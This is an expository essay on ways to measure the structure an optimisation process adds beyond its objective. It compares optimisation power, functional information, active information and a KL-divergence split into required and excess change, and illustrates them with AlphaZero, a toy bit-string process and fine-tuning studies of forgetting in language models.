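# Measuring the complexity that an optimisation process adds to a system

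## What would it mean for an optimiser to add complexity?

An optimisation process tends to move a system towards states that rank higher by some ordering, whether or not anything intends it. Examples are natural selection and gradient descent, which trains most neural networks by repeatedly making small adjustments to their numerical weights to reduce an error score. The objective of an optimisation process is the ordering or score by which it selects, as specified before anyone looks at the result. Optimisation processes often produce far more structure than their objectives specify, and several branches of mathematics offer ways to measure the surplus. These methods give different answers, partly because they measure different things.

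AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, is a convenient case. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave it the rules of chess, a network structured to match the board's grid, a cap on the length of games and a setting for random exploration scaled to the usual number of legal moves, but no human games or advice. The network started with random weights and played 44 million games against itself. Gradient descent adjusted the weights to predict each game's result and the moves favoured by a search through possible continuations. After four hours, AlphaZero had overtaken Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion. After nine hours, the fully trained version lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish.

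The body of AlphaZero's trained network has 19 blocks of two convolutional layers each (*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, 2023), and each layer applies 256 filters to the board (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2021). A filter covers 3 × 3 squares and reads 256 channels, so a layer holds 3 × 3 × 256 × 256 = 589,824 weights. The 38 layers together hold about 22 million weights, or roughly 90 megabytes at 32 bits a weight. Yet the rules of chess and the learning algorithm are both simple to describe. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) remark in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that it is surprisingly hard to say where the information in those weights came from, since the standard theories seem to imply that AlphaZero learned almost nothing. Their proposed solution depends on how much computing the observer can do.

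### Three different amounts

"The complexity that training added" could mean the complexity of the result, the part of it that the objective required, or the part that the optimiser caused. People easily confuse these, and AlphaZero shows how much they can differ.

The complexity of the result is how much information it takes to describe the finished weights. File size is a poor measure of this because the network's 22 million weights filled the same 90 megabytes before training, when they were random numbers.

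The objective required whatever any system would need to score as well as the optimised one. This can include features that are not part of the objective itself. AlphaZero was trained to minimise an error score with terms for mispredicting the game's result, mispredicting the search's moves and having large weights. None of these terms refers to piece values or king safety. Yet McGrath and colleagues found that the network's evaluation of positions came to reflect piece values close to those in chess books, and that king safety and mobility began to predict that evaluation later in training than material did. A second training run developed human chess concepts in a very similar way. This is some evidence that winning at chess requires those concepts, though both runs also used the same architecture, which may have favoured them.

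We would also need to separate what the optimiser caused from what came from its input, its environment or chance. In the Ruy Lopez, a chess opening, Black has two good third moves with no major difference between them, according to chess theory. McGrath and colleagues compared four networks trained from different random seeds (the numbers that start a random-number generator). Two of the networks put 93% and 89% of their probability on the knight move known as the Berlin defence, and the other two put 89% and 86% on a pawn move. An untrained network has no such preference, so training caused each network to have a favourite, but which move it favours seems to depend on the seed. Crediting the optimiser with everything in the final weights would therefore ignore the role of chance.

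### Bits, distributions and programs

A bit is the amount of information needed to tell which of two equally likely possibilities occurred. An outcome of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits. Any particular sequence of ten fair coin tosses has probability 1/1,024, so it carries 10 bits.

Shannon entropy is the average of that quantity over everything that might happen:

H = Σ p log₂(1/p)

The entropy of a distribution over outcomes equals, to within one bit, the shortest average length of a message that reports the outcome (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2004, *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*). White has 20 legal first moves in chess. An untrained AlphaZero network gives them about equal probability, so the entropy of its first move is about log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits. After a million training steps, McGrath and colleagues measured 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 bits in three runs. This fall does not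 by itself measure what the network learned. In recorded human games, first-move entropy rose from 0.33 bits for the years 1400 to 1800 to 1.87 bits at the end of the twentieth century, and nobody thinks that chess players had become worse.

The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) compares two distributions. It is the expected number of extra bits needed to encode samples from one distribution, P, with a code built for another, Q:

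D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x)/Q(x)]

If Q gives all 20 first moves the same probability, the formula reduces to log₂ 20 − H(P), and the first of the trained networks is 4.32 − 2.76 = 1.56 bits from its starting distribution. The order of the two distributions matters. A coin that always lands heads is 1 bit from a fair coin, but the distance in the other direction is infinite, because a code built for the always-heads coin has no codeword for tails.

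In the study of optimisation, Q is usually a baseline, the probability distribution over outcomes that would hold without the optimisation. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, describes it as a measure of the "unoptimized probabilities", and notes that one can simply count the outcomes if there are finitely many. If every string of 1,000 bits is equally likely, the chance that the first 100 bits are all 1 is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 in 10³¹. The choice of baseline is open to dispute and changes the result. If White opens with the king's pawn, that outcome carries 4.32 bits against a baseline of random moves, but only 1 bit against a population of players half of whom open that way. Yudkowsky points out that people make the second kind of judgement without noticing, and so give little credit to a solution that seems obvious to a human, even if a chimpanzee would find it very hard.

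Entropy and KL divergence are defined for distributions, so they don't measure the complexity of a single object. Grünwald and Vitányi illustrate this with a source that can send only two messages. Its entropy is at most 1 bit, but each message can be arbitrarily complex. Kolmogorov complexity applies to single objects. It is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a given string and then halts. A string of a million bits that alternate between 0 and 1 has a very short program, which needs a loop and the number 500,000, which is 19 bits long. Most strings have no such program, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. Fewer than one string in 1,024 has a program at least 10 bits shorter than itself.

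The shortest program for a string depends on the programming language. But a program in one language will run in another once an interpreter precedes it, so changing the language changes the complexity of any string by at most a fixed number of bits. *Information vs Dimension* (2024) states this as the invariance theorem. It also states that the average Kolmogorov complexity of the outcomes of a computable distribution equals the distribution's entropy, up to a constant that depends on the length of the program needed to compute the distribution. Such constants are negligible for very long strings, but for short ones they can be larger than the complexity being measured. If the interpreter takes 2,000 bits, the theorem guarantees almost nothing about the complexity of a 1,000-bit string.

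The last tool is coarse-graining, which means grouping a system's detailed states into the fewer states that an observer distinguishes. A patch of 100 black or white cells can be in 2¹⁰⁰ states, but an observer who records only how many cells are black distinguishes 101, and needs under 7 bits to specify one. Aaronson, in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, describes a simulation of cream mixing into coffee in which the image of the cup is blurred and then compressed, and the size of the compressed file is taken as the "apparent complexity". *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) applies this approach to neural networks, with a form of compression that discards fine detail in the weights before counting bits.

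### A running example

AlphaZero and living populations are too complicated for exact calculations, so the three cases below use a toy process that outputs strings of 1,000 bits. The baseline is uniform (every string is equally likely), and the objective rewards only having the first 100 bits all be 1. In each case, the process fully meets the objective on every run. The cases differ in the other 900 bits, which don't affect the reward.

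| Case | The last 900 bits | Entropy of the output over many runs | Shortest program for one typical output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Random, drawn afresh on every run | 900 bits | About 900 bits |
| B | The same arbitrary values on every run | 0 bits | About 900 bits |
| C | Output of a pseudorandom generator, with a fresh 128-bit seed on every run | 128 bits | About 128 bits, plus the generator |

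In case A, the last 900 bits are exactly as they would be under the baseline. In case B, they are the same in every output, as if someone had tossed a coin 900 times before the first run and copied the results into each one.

Case C uses a pseudorandom generator, a function that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can tell from a truly random one with more than a negligible advantage. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but modern cryptography depends on them. A 128-bit seed allows about 3 × 10³⁸ outputs, a tiny fraction of the 8 × 10²⁷⁰ ways to fill 900 places. If no two seeds give the same output, the entropy is 128 bits. Anyone who knows the generator can specify an output by giving its seed.

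In all three cases, a single output looks like 100 ones followed by 900 bits with no visible pattern. A second run is enough to identify case B. An observer with ordinary computing power cannot distinguish A from C even with further runs, but an observer who could try every seed could do so immediately.

### What a measure should do

Suppose someone proposes a measure of the complexity that an optimisation process adds beyond its objective. Six tests seem fair.

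1. The measure is zero without optimisation. An untrained network has as many weights as a trained one, and a process that outputs strings straight from the baseline has added nothing to them.

2. Noise does not raise it. Szabo (1994), in *Measuring Complexity*, observes that a hot gas takes a great many bits to describe, and so does the DNA of a California condor; a count of bits does not show which of the two has a history of selection behind it. Trained weights mix the two kinds of content. They keep a lot of random information from their starting values and from the randomness of training itself, as *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* points out.

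3. It subtracts what the objective required. In the toy process that is the 100 leading ones. The subtraction is only honest if the analyst fixes the objective beforehand. Yudkowsky raises the case of a coin that someone tosses 30 times: how does one know that no mind wanted exactly that string? An analyst free to name the target afterwards could find 30 bits of achievement in any 30 tosses.

4. It attributes the rest to a cause. Something put the 900 values into case B, and it may have been the optimiser, its starting state or its surroundings. Biology has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Shalizi (1999), in *Complexity Measures*, a notebook that he has since updated, asks whether living things show any trend towards greater complexity, and lists selection, chance and mere "plenty of room at the top" among the possible explanations. A bare increase would fit any of them.

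5. People can estimate it from data they could actually collect. Shalizi is scathing on this point: most of the proposed measures, he complains, are impossible to calculate for anything one would care about. No algorithm computes Kolmogorov complexity in general, and compressing a file gives only an upper bound. Quantities defined over distributions have a different problem, since they may need a great many runs, and the comparison of replies to the Ruy Lopez rested on four.

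6. It does not change with the analyst's description. Before any measuring starts, someone has to choose the states to distinguish, the baseline, the description language, the computing budget, the objective and the boundary of the system. Together these choices make up the observer's model. If two competent analysts choose differently and get different answers for the same process, the number belongs partly to them.

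A single measure may not be able to pass all six tests, and some of them conflict. For example, the obvious way to keep noise out of a score is to ignore fine detail, but someone has to decide which detail counts as fine. That decision is a coarse-graining, which is part of the observer's model.

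## Does the difficulty of the target measure the structure produced?

One way to measure an optimisation process is by how unlikely its result would have been without it. Chance almost never produces a working cell or a network that plays good chess, so perhaps the improbability of a result can be used to measure its structure. Work on artificial intelligence, the origin of life and intelligent design uses much the same formula for this improbability.

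### Optimisation power

Yudkowsky's version needs an ordering of outcomes and a baseline. Take the outcome that the process reached, and add up the baseline probabilities of all the outcomes that rank at least as high. The total is the chance of doing at least as well by luck. Optimisation power is minus the base-2 logarithm of that chance:

OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x)

*Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a review of such proposals, gives the example of a process that achieves the second-best of eight outcomes. If all eight are equally likely, the chance of doing at least that well is 2/8, so the optimisation power is −log₂(1/4) = 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits, and the worst would score 0 because every outcome is at least as good.

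The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable. *Measuring Optimization Power* points out that it would take far more than a trillion random reorderings of the letters in a book to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. The logarithm also lets us add the measures of independent achievements, since their probabilities multiply.

A process that does no optimising still scores above zero on average. If we draw one of the eight outcomes at random, its optimisation power averages 1.09 bits, and this average approaches 1.44 bits as the number of equally likely outcomes grows. This hardly matters for a score of 100 bits, but in a small problem it can outweigh the effect of the optimisation.

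A high score is not always evidence that an optimiser was at work. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post imagines knowing in advance that any optimiser in the area would achieve at least 100 bits. An outcome worth 10 bits would then be evidence against an optimiser, even though an outcome that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 tries.

Another complaint, in *How to measure optimisation power*, is that the bits measure how hard a solution is to find and not how good it is. One reply in the discussion there seems right. Suppose solutions score between 0 and 1, and half of them score at least 0.99. One bit of optimisation gets you to 0.99, and a further 100 bits can add at most 0.01, because the problem itself leaves little room for improvement.

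A second objection from the same discussion bears more directly on structure. We can infer very little about how sophisticated a successful algorithm is from the chance of succeeding by luck. In one task, you get x and z and must find the y for which x + y = z, which is subtraction. In another, you get a logical formula and must find true-or-false values for its variables that make it true, a task for which nobody knows an efficient general method. We can choose the problem sizes so that a random guess has the same chance of success at both. A program that can only subtract then scores as many bits as a program that could solve a whole class of notoriously hard problems.

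### Functional information

In 2003 the biologist Jack Szostak proposed a measure for molecules that he called functional information. *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity* (2007) extends it to other systems. Choose a function, such as binding to a particular target, and a number E for how well a configuration performs it. Let F(E) be the fraction of all possible configurations that perform at least that well. Then

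I(E) = −log₂ F(E)

This is optimisation power with a uniform baseline and with the function as the ordering.

The paper's first example is a ten-letter message reporting a fire. Perhaps 1,000 strings, such as FIREONMAIN or MAPLENMAIN, would bring the fire department to roughly the right corner. There are 26¹⁰ strings of ten letters, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁴, so about one in 1.4 × 10¹¹ works. The functional information is therefore log₂(1.4 × 10¹¹), or about 37 bits (the paper gives 36).

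The paper also discusses laboratory measurements by Carothers and colleagues, published in 2004, of RNA molecules that bind to GTP, a small molecule found in all cells. They identified 11 classes of binder. A tenfold gain in binding strength required about 10 more bits, meaning the stronger binders were about 1,000 times rarer among random sequences. The classes with more stems (stretches where the strand folds back and pairs with itself) were rarer and could bind more tightly. For these molecules, difficulty and structure seem to rise together, though the data are sparse.

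The formula doesn't guarantee that the difficulty of the target measures the structure produced. The same paper considers strings of 100 digits and defines their function as the number of 1s they contain. The string of all 1s has the most functional information, but it is also one of the simplest strings possible.

Simulation allows larger samples. In the Avida software, small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. The 2007 study generated 10 million random Avida genomes, each a list of 300 instructions of 26 kinds, and counted how often each one carried out the logical operation NAND. Functional information rose smoothly with the count over most of the range, but jumped between 48 and 49 executions and between 58 and 59. The jumps, which reappeared whenever the researchers repeated the experiment, suggest that the genomes fall into separate families of solutions, each with its own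 maximum count.

A sample of 10 million genomes can't resolve more than log₂(10⁷), or about 23 bits. If only one genome reached some level of function, it would have 300 × log₂ 26, or about 1,410 bits. The sampled genomes were all random, with no selection, so the sample measured how rare each level of performance is. An evolved genome would get the same score as a random one with the same NAND count, however it was built.

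### A law of increasing functional information?

Wong, Cleland and colleagues (2023), in *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, propose that a system's functional information will increase if many of its possible configurations undergo selection for one or more functions. They offer this as a law of nature on a par with the laws of thermodynamics, intended to cover stars and minerals as well as living things. A "function" can be as basic as stability.

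Part of the law is true by definition. As long as the set of possible configurations stays the same, a higher level of function can't be more common than a lower one, because every configuration that reaches the higher level also reaches the lower. Raising the degree of function therefore can't lower functional information. The claim is more substantial when the set of possible configurations grows, which Wong and colleagues name as a second cause of increase. But that growth can also lower functional information. In the Avida experiments, the fraction of random genomes that could do anything useful was higher for longer genomes, so lengthening the genome made the same modest function more likely to arise by chance and lowered its functional information.

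Calculating the quantity requires knowing how well every possible configuration performs, which Wong and colleagues accept is not currently feasible for most complex evolving systems. They suggest a test on Titan, Saturn's largest moon, where ultraviolet light turns atmospheric methane into hydrogen and organic compounds, including acetylene. If acetylene on the surface forms graphene, which holds hydrogen well, the stored hydrogen could react to make new methane and help sustain the atmosphere the cycle depends on. NASA's Dragonfly mission could look for the graphene. Finding it would support the idea that such a cycle exists, but would not give the quantity in bits, and graphene might form there for chemical reasons unrelated to its usefulness.

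The biologist Root-Bernstein objected in a letter that the proposal misuses the phrase "selection for" and overlooks how widespread simple organisms are. In *Reply to Root-Bernstein*, Wong, Bartlett and colleagues (2024) called the first point a matter of semantics. On the second, they replied that bacteria live in complex communities and that the functional information of Earth's biosphere "has clearly increased with time", though they gave no figure for the increase.

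The evolutionary geneticist Michael Lynch was harsher. In *Complexity myths and the misappropriation of evolutionary theory* (2025), he accused this group and the proponents of another measure, assembly theory, of ignoring a century of work on evolution. Why Evolution Is True's *Michael Lynch takes apart two attempts to forge new evolutionary "laws"* (2025) quotes his case at length. He complains that the law has no usable definitions of function and information, and no method or data. He also argues that complexity often grows for reasons other than selection. In subfunctionalisation, for example, a gene is duplicated and each copy then loses part of its function, so the organism needs two genes for a job that one used to do. Lynch says this happens where populations are small and chance overwhelms selection, and he asks how anyone is supposed to relate the number of genes to functional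 information.

After subfunctionalisation, the organism has more parts but does the same job equally well. If we hold the set of possible genomes fixed, its functional information for that job, which is a measure based on difficulty, hasn't changed.

Evolution can also make organisms simpler by any ordinary standard. Tapeworms, for example, have lost their digestive system and many of their senses. Why Evolution Is True treats this as an immediate refutation of Wong and colleagues' law. It doesn't quite refute the law, because they allow for cases in which selection shrinks a genome and removes some functions while the functional information of the selected function rises. But that defence gives up the law's connection with structure, since the law could then be true even if organisms were getting simpler.

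*Selection for Function in Complex Distributed Pathological Systems* acknowledges the dispute over selection for function but describes the concept as gaining ground, and applies it to tumours. Thomas (2026), in *Selection for Function, Persistence, and Darwinian Evolution*, both builds on the concept and criticises it, with attention to systems that persist without clear reproduction or inheritance. *Exploring tumorigenesis as a process of phenotypic state-space exploration and selective funneling* reports that Wong's group has added two mechanisms to the framework, the exploration of possible states and the "selective funneling" that keeps only some of them. The paper uses the framework to describe tumours, and does not treat the framework's conditions as necessary or sufficient for evolution in the classical sense. These papers develop the concept of selection for function, which is a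 separate problem from calculating the bits.

### What would a better measure have to satisfy?

Optimisation power and functional information both start from a ranking of outcomes, which may not be enough to compare processes with uncertain results. Suppose there are five outcomes, from A (worst) to E (best). One process gives B 30% of the time and D 70% of the time. Another gives A 40% of the time and E 60% of the time. We can't tell from the ranking alone which process did better.

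We could average the bits. If the five outcomes are equally likely under the baseline, the first process averages 1.02 bits and the second 1.39. But the second average is higher only because an outcome at least as good as E is rarer than one at least as good as D, and the gap would be the same if E were barely better than D and A were a catastrophe. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* adds that averaging treats the bits as a reward to maximise, so it is unclear why one would start from a ranking.

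The natural remedy is a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number so that the gaps between outcomes mean something. Like the Celsius and Fahrenheit temperature scales, a utility scale has an arbitrary zero and an arbitrary unit. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* looks for a measure in bits that uses utilities properly and doesn't find one. Later in 2023 its authors set out what they wanted more formally. Their first six requirements, for utilities that are not the same for every outcome, are these:

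1. The measure is continuous, so a tiny change in the probabilities or utilities never makes it jump.
2. Multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number makes no difference.
3. Adding the same number to all the utilities makes no difference.
4. The measure is zero whenever expected utility is the same as under the baseline.
5. Higher expected utility always means a higher score.
6. If a process is a random mixture of two others, its score is the same mixture of their scores.

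A seventh, informal requirement was that the measure should be interesting, which included not being expected utility under another name.

Each of these looks harmless, but their Proposition 1 shows that the first six together leave almost nothing to choose. By the sixth, the measure must be an average of scores for individual outcomes. By the fifth, those scores must rank all uncertain prospects exactly as expected utility does. A theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern then says that the scores must be the original utilities, up to a change of unit and zero, and the fourth requirement fixes the zero at the baseline average. One measure that qualifies is

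(expected utility achieved − expected utility under the baseline) / (best utility − worst utility)

The proposition does not rule out that some other, subtle choice of unit would be illuminating. But every measure that satisfies the six requirements is a rescaled expected utility, so it is hard to see how one could meet the seventh.

Yudkowsky's measure avoids the problem by breaking some of the requirements, and a small example shows how badly it breaks them. Suppose three outcomes, with utilities 0, 3 and 4, are equally likely by chance. Process a always produces the middle outcome. Process b produces the worst half the time and the best half the time. A random draw is at least as good as the middle outcome with probability 2/3, so the measure assigns that outcome log₂(3/2) = 0.58 bits. It assigns log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits to the best outcome and zero to the worst.

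| Process | Expected utility | Average optimisation power |
|---|---|---|
| a: always the middle outcome | 3 | 0.58 bits |
| b: worst or best, half each | 2 | 0.79 bits |
| Baseline: all three equally likely | 2.33 | 0.72 bits |

Process b has the highest optimisation power but the lowest expected utility, which makes it worse than leaving things to chance. Process a is clearly the best of the three by utility, yet it has less optimisation power than the baseline.

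Someone who cares only about rankings might not mind, since the example depends on the utilities, and natural selection and gradient descent may not need utilities at all. Another option is to drop the sixth requirement, as Scott Garrabrant's proposal does. But switching from rankings to utilities doesn't help measure structure, because two outcomes with the same utility get the same score under any rescaling, even if one is much more structured than the other.

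### Active information

William Dembski and Robert Marks, both proponents of intelligent design, use a measure that looks at how often a search succeeds. Let p be the probability that a blind search hits the target, and q the probability that the search under study does. The active information is

I₊ = log₂(q/p)

If q = 1, the active information is −log₂ p, which equals the optimisation power of hitting the target. For the toy process, p is 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and every run succeeds, so the active information is 100 bits. If only half the runs succeeded, it would be 99 bits.

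Dembski and Marks add a conservation theorem to this. In its simplest form, it treats a search as a probability distribution over possible outcomes. If the search is itself chosen at random, in a way that favours no outcome over any other, its average success rate is p, the same as blind luck. At most a fraction p/q of searches can therefore succeed with probability q or more, since a larger fraction would pull the average above p. Finding such a search by luck requires at least log₂(q/p) bits, which is exactly the active information it provides. Dembski and Marks take this to show that a successful evolutionary search must have got its information from some source, which they argue is an intelligence.

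The theorem is correct, but it applies to searches drawn uniformly at random from all possible searches. Critics including the mathematician Olle Häggström have objected to the corresponding assumption that fitness landscapes, which assign a fitness to each possible genome, are drawn uniformly too. An average over all possible landscapes is dominated by those in which changing a single letter of a genome gives a fitness unrelated to the old one, and evolution would fail on nearly all of these. In nature, though, an organism with one mutation usually does about as well as its parents, because similar molecules tend to behave similarly. Nobody has given a good reason to think the landscapes found in nature are a uniform sample of all possible ones.

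A variant of the toy process shows how much the objective matters. Suppose the objective gave one point for every 1 among the first 100 bits. A procedure that flips one of those bits at random, and keeps the change only if the score improves, would reach 100 ones after about 450 flips from a typical random start. If we reassigned the same scores to the strings at random, the procedure would do no better than guessing. Its 100 bits of active information therefore come largely from the way the objective rewards each small improvement. Active information measures only the total, so it can't show how much is due to the algorithm and how much to the objective.

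The same point undercuts arguments that a protein with high functional information could not have evolved. These arguments depend on an accurate estimate of how rare the function is among random sequences, which is difficult to get. They also assume that this rarity determines how hard the protein is to evolve, which is false because evolution builds on sequences that already work.

### Scoring the running example

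All three cases of the toy process meet the objective on every run, against a chance of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ under the baseline.

| Measure | Case A: fresh random bits | Case B: same bits every run | Case C: pseudorandom bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation power | 100 bits | 100 bits | 100 bits |
| Functional information | 100 bits | 100 bits | 100 bits |
| Active information | 100 bits | 100 bits | 100 bits |

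Rescaled expected utility is no better at distinguishing the three cases. With a utility of 1 for success and 0 for failure, they all score 1 to within one part in 10³⁰.

The formulas could not have given different answers, because they depend only on how well an output meets the objective. Yudkowsky presents this as an advantage. He describes an operation that forces a switch into the position that saves the world. By the second law of thermodynamics, the operation must also move one bit of entropy somewhere else, perhaps as a photon of waste heat. The measure leaves out the photon because nobody cares about it. It also leaves out the last 900 bits of the toy output, but those are what we wanted to know about. Likewise, two chess programs that win equally often would have the same optimisation power even if one had come to represent king safety and the other consulted an enormous table of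 moves.

So these measures count selection for the objective and miss any structure beyond it. We can't capture the remaining 900 bits by choosing the target after seeing the output. If we define the target as the exact string that case B produced, its optimisation power rises to 1,000 bits, but the same method would give 1,000 bits to any output of case A.

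## How much did the optimiser change beyond what its objective required?

Optimisation power is the same in all three cases of the toy process because it depends only on what the objective rewards. We could instead start with everything the process changed and subtract the smallest change that would have met the objective equally well.

### Garrabrant's proposal

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant proposed a measure of optimisation that starts from disturbance, meaning how far an action moves the world from the baseline, wanted or not. The optimiser gets credit only for the least disturbance that would have achieved an expected utility at least as high as the action did. Any further disturbance is wasted motion. With KL divergence as the measure of disturbance, the credit is the smallest value of D(p‖p′), where p is the baseline and p′ can be any distribution whose expected utility is at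 least as high as the action's. If the action lowers expected utility, the score is negative, and its size is the least disturbance needed to get back to the baseline's expected utility.

In the earlier example of three equally likely outcomes with utilities 0, 3 and 4, a process that always produces the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3. Probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 would achieve the same expected utility with a divergence of 0.14 bits, so the process scores 0.14 bits. A process that produces the worst or the best outcome with equal probability does worse than the baseline and scores −0.02 bits. Average optimisation power put these two processes in the wrong order. Garrabrant's measure ranks them correctly, but it drops the requirement about random mixtures.

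For the toy process, however, this score is infinite. The process never fails, so a code built for its outputs has no codewords for the failures that make up almost all of the baseline. If the process failed once in 100 runs, the score would be about log₂ 100 = 6.6 bits, whether the objective required 100 leading ones or 500. When success by chance is very rare, this direction of the divergence mostly measures how reliably the process succeeds.

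Swapping the two distributions solves the problem. The minimum value of D(p′‖p) is 100 bits if the toy process always succeeds, and 98.9 bits if it fails once in 100 runs.

### Splitting the change in two

In this second direction, the total change splits exactly into a part that the score required and a part that it didn't. Let p be the baseline, q the distribution of outcomes that the process produces, u(x) the score of outcome x, and c the expected score under q. Define a new distribution by reweighting the baseline:

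p\*(x) = p(x) · 2^(βu(x)) / Z

Here β is the number that makes the expected score equal c, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Then

D(q‖p) = D(q‖p\*) + D(p\*‖p)

The proof takes only a few lines. By the definition of p\*, log₂[p\*(x)/p(x)] = βu(x) − log₂ Z. Splitting the logarithm in D(q‖p) gives

D(q‖p) = Σ q log₂(q/p\*) + Σ q log₂(p\*/p) = D(q‖p\*) + βc − log₂ Z

The distribution p\* also has expected score c, so

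D(p\*‖p) = Σ p\* log₂(p\*/p) = βc − log₂ Z

Substituting the second line into the first gives the identity. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. So p\* is closer to the baseline than any other distribution with the same expected score.

If c is the highest possible score, no finite β works. p\* is then the baseline restricted to the top-scoring outcomes and rescaled, and the same argument applies because p\*/p is constant on those outcomes.

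The identity, particularly associated with the mathematician Imre Csiszár, comes from information geometry, which treats probability distributions as points in a space. It is called a Pythagorean identity because the divergences add up as squared lengths do in a right-angled triangle.

We can call D(p\*‖p) the required part of the change and D(q‖p\*) the excess divergence. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, derive the same subtraction for answers that are either right or wrong. They call the remainder "excess KL drift" and use it to explain why language models lose old skills during further training. They don't propose it as a measure of added complexity. That use seems to be new, so it needs testing.

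For the process that always produces the middle of three outcomes, the total divergence is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. Only 0.12 bits are required, because probabilities of about 0.16, 0.36 and 0.48 would give the same expected utility. The other 1.46 bits are excess, because the process removed all uncertainty about the outcome when its score didn't require that.

### Scoring the toy process

In the toy process, p\* gives equal probability to all 2⁹⁰⁰ strings that begin with 100 ones. The required part is therefore 100 bits in every case, the same as the optimisation power. The excess is 900 bits minus the entropy of the output.

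| Case | Total divergence | Required part | Excess divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: fresh random bits | 100 bits | 100 bits | 0 bits |
| B: same bits every run | 1,000 bits | 100 bits | 900 bits |
| C: pseudorandom bits | 872 bits | 100 bits | 772 bits |

This is the first measure to give the three cases different scores. It is zero for a process that doesn't change the baseline, and the random bits in case A don't raise it.

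This quantity is much harder to estimate than to define. In case C, we would expect to need roughly 2⁶⁴ runs (about 2 × 10¹⁹) before any output appeared twice. Until then, a tally of the outputs would look just like a tally from case A. We would need to know the probability of each output, not just have a sample of outputs.

The result also depends on which runs we pool. For example, two of the four AlphaZero networks prefer one reply to the Ruy Lopez, and the other two prefer another. Suppose that each network gave all its remaining probability to the reply it didn't prefer, and that an even split would have scored equally well. Each network would then have between 0.42 and 0.63 bits of excess on that move. If we pooled the four, the preferences would nearly cancel and the excess would be less than 0.001 bits. We can use the separate figures to measure how strongly each trained network favours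 one reply, and the pooled figure to measure whether the training procedure favours one.

### RL's Razor

Language models are well suited to studying divergence because they give an explicit probability for every response. We can estimate the divergence between two models by drawing responses from one and averaging the logarithm of the ratio between its probability for each response and the other's. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) used divergence to study catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns a new one. The baseline was an already trained model, and the optimisation was fine-tuning, which is further training on a new task.

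They compared supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate example answers from an outside source, with reinforcement learning, where it generates its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. The reward depended only on success, with no penalty for moving away from the base model.

Shenfeld and colleagues trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to do mathematics, answer chemistry questions and use software tools, and a robot-control model with 7 billion parameters to pick up a can. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between new and old skills that reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning could each achieve. They tested the language models' old skills on six standard benchmarks, which included general knowledge and programming, and the robot's old skills on opening and closing drawers.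 Reinforcement learning improved the new skill with almost no loss of old ones. Supervised fine-tuning could reach similar performance on the new task, but only with substantial forgetting, which was worst for mathematics.

Two models that start from the same base and reach the same accuracy on the new task have the same required change, because that part depends only on the base model and the score. If D(q‖p) is larger for one of them, the whole difference is excess change.

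A smaller experiment in the same paper closely resembles the toy process. A simple network had to classify images of handwritten digits as even or odd by naming a digit, and any even digit counted as correct if the image showed an even digit. Shenfeld and colleagues first trained the network on digits and on pictures of clothing. They then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how well it still recognised the clothing.

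One set of supervised examples taught the network to answer 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. This is an arbitrary commitment like the one in case B. If the base network spread its correct answers equally over five digits, always giving the same answer would add an excess of log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits per image. A second set of examples used two labels for even digits and two for odd ones, which would reduce the excess to 1.32 bits if the network chose between them equally. Reinforcement learning rewarded any answer of the right parity, so the network could keep its original spread of correct answers.

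Forgetting followed a single curve when plotted against the divergence on the new task, regardless of the network's training method or labels. A quadratic curve in D(base‖tuned), Garrabrant's direction, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. Divergence in the opposite direction accounted for 93%, and three measures of weight change accounted for between 34% and 58%. For the language models, the fit with D(base‖tuned) was weaker, at 71%.

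These are correlations, but Shenfeld and colleagues also intervened on the divergence. They calculated which always-correct distribution over labels was closest to the base network, and generated supervised examples from it. Training on these examples caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. The divergence they minimised, D(base‖target), is strictly infinite for any target that is never wrong. But if we allow a tiny chance of error and let it shrink to zero, minimising either direction of the divergence gives the same target, p\*. So the supervised method did best when its examples had no excess.

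The theoretical explanation also relies on p\*. If we draw answers from a model and discard the wrong ones, the rest follow p\*, the always-correct distribution closest to that model. Shenfeld and colleagues show that a basic reinforcement-learning update moves the model towards this distribution. They prove that, under certain conditions, repeated updates lead to the always-correct model closest to the starting point, among those the network can represent. Supervised fine-tuning moves the model towards whatever examples it is trained on, which may be far from the starting point. One of the conditions is that the distributions the network can represent form an exponential family, which they acknowledge is not generally true of neural networks.

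Reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning because the model learns from its own answers, not because it learns from mistakes as well as successes. Shenfeld and colleagues tested both explanations. A version of reinforcement learning that ignored the model's wrong answers behaved like ordinary reinforcement learning, while a method that learned from an outside model's wrong answers behaved like supervised fine-tuning.

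### Does the relationship hold up?

Several groups have confirmed that reinforcement learning tends to cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found this for Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters, on tasks in instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic. *GFT* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning moved a mathematics language model furthest from its base model and caused severe forgetting.

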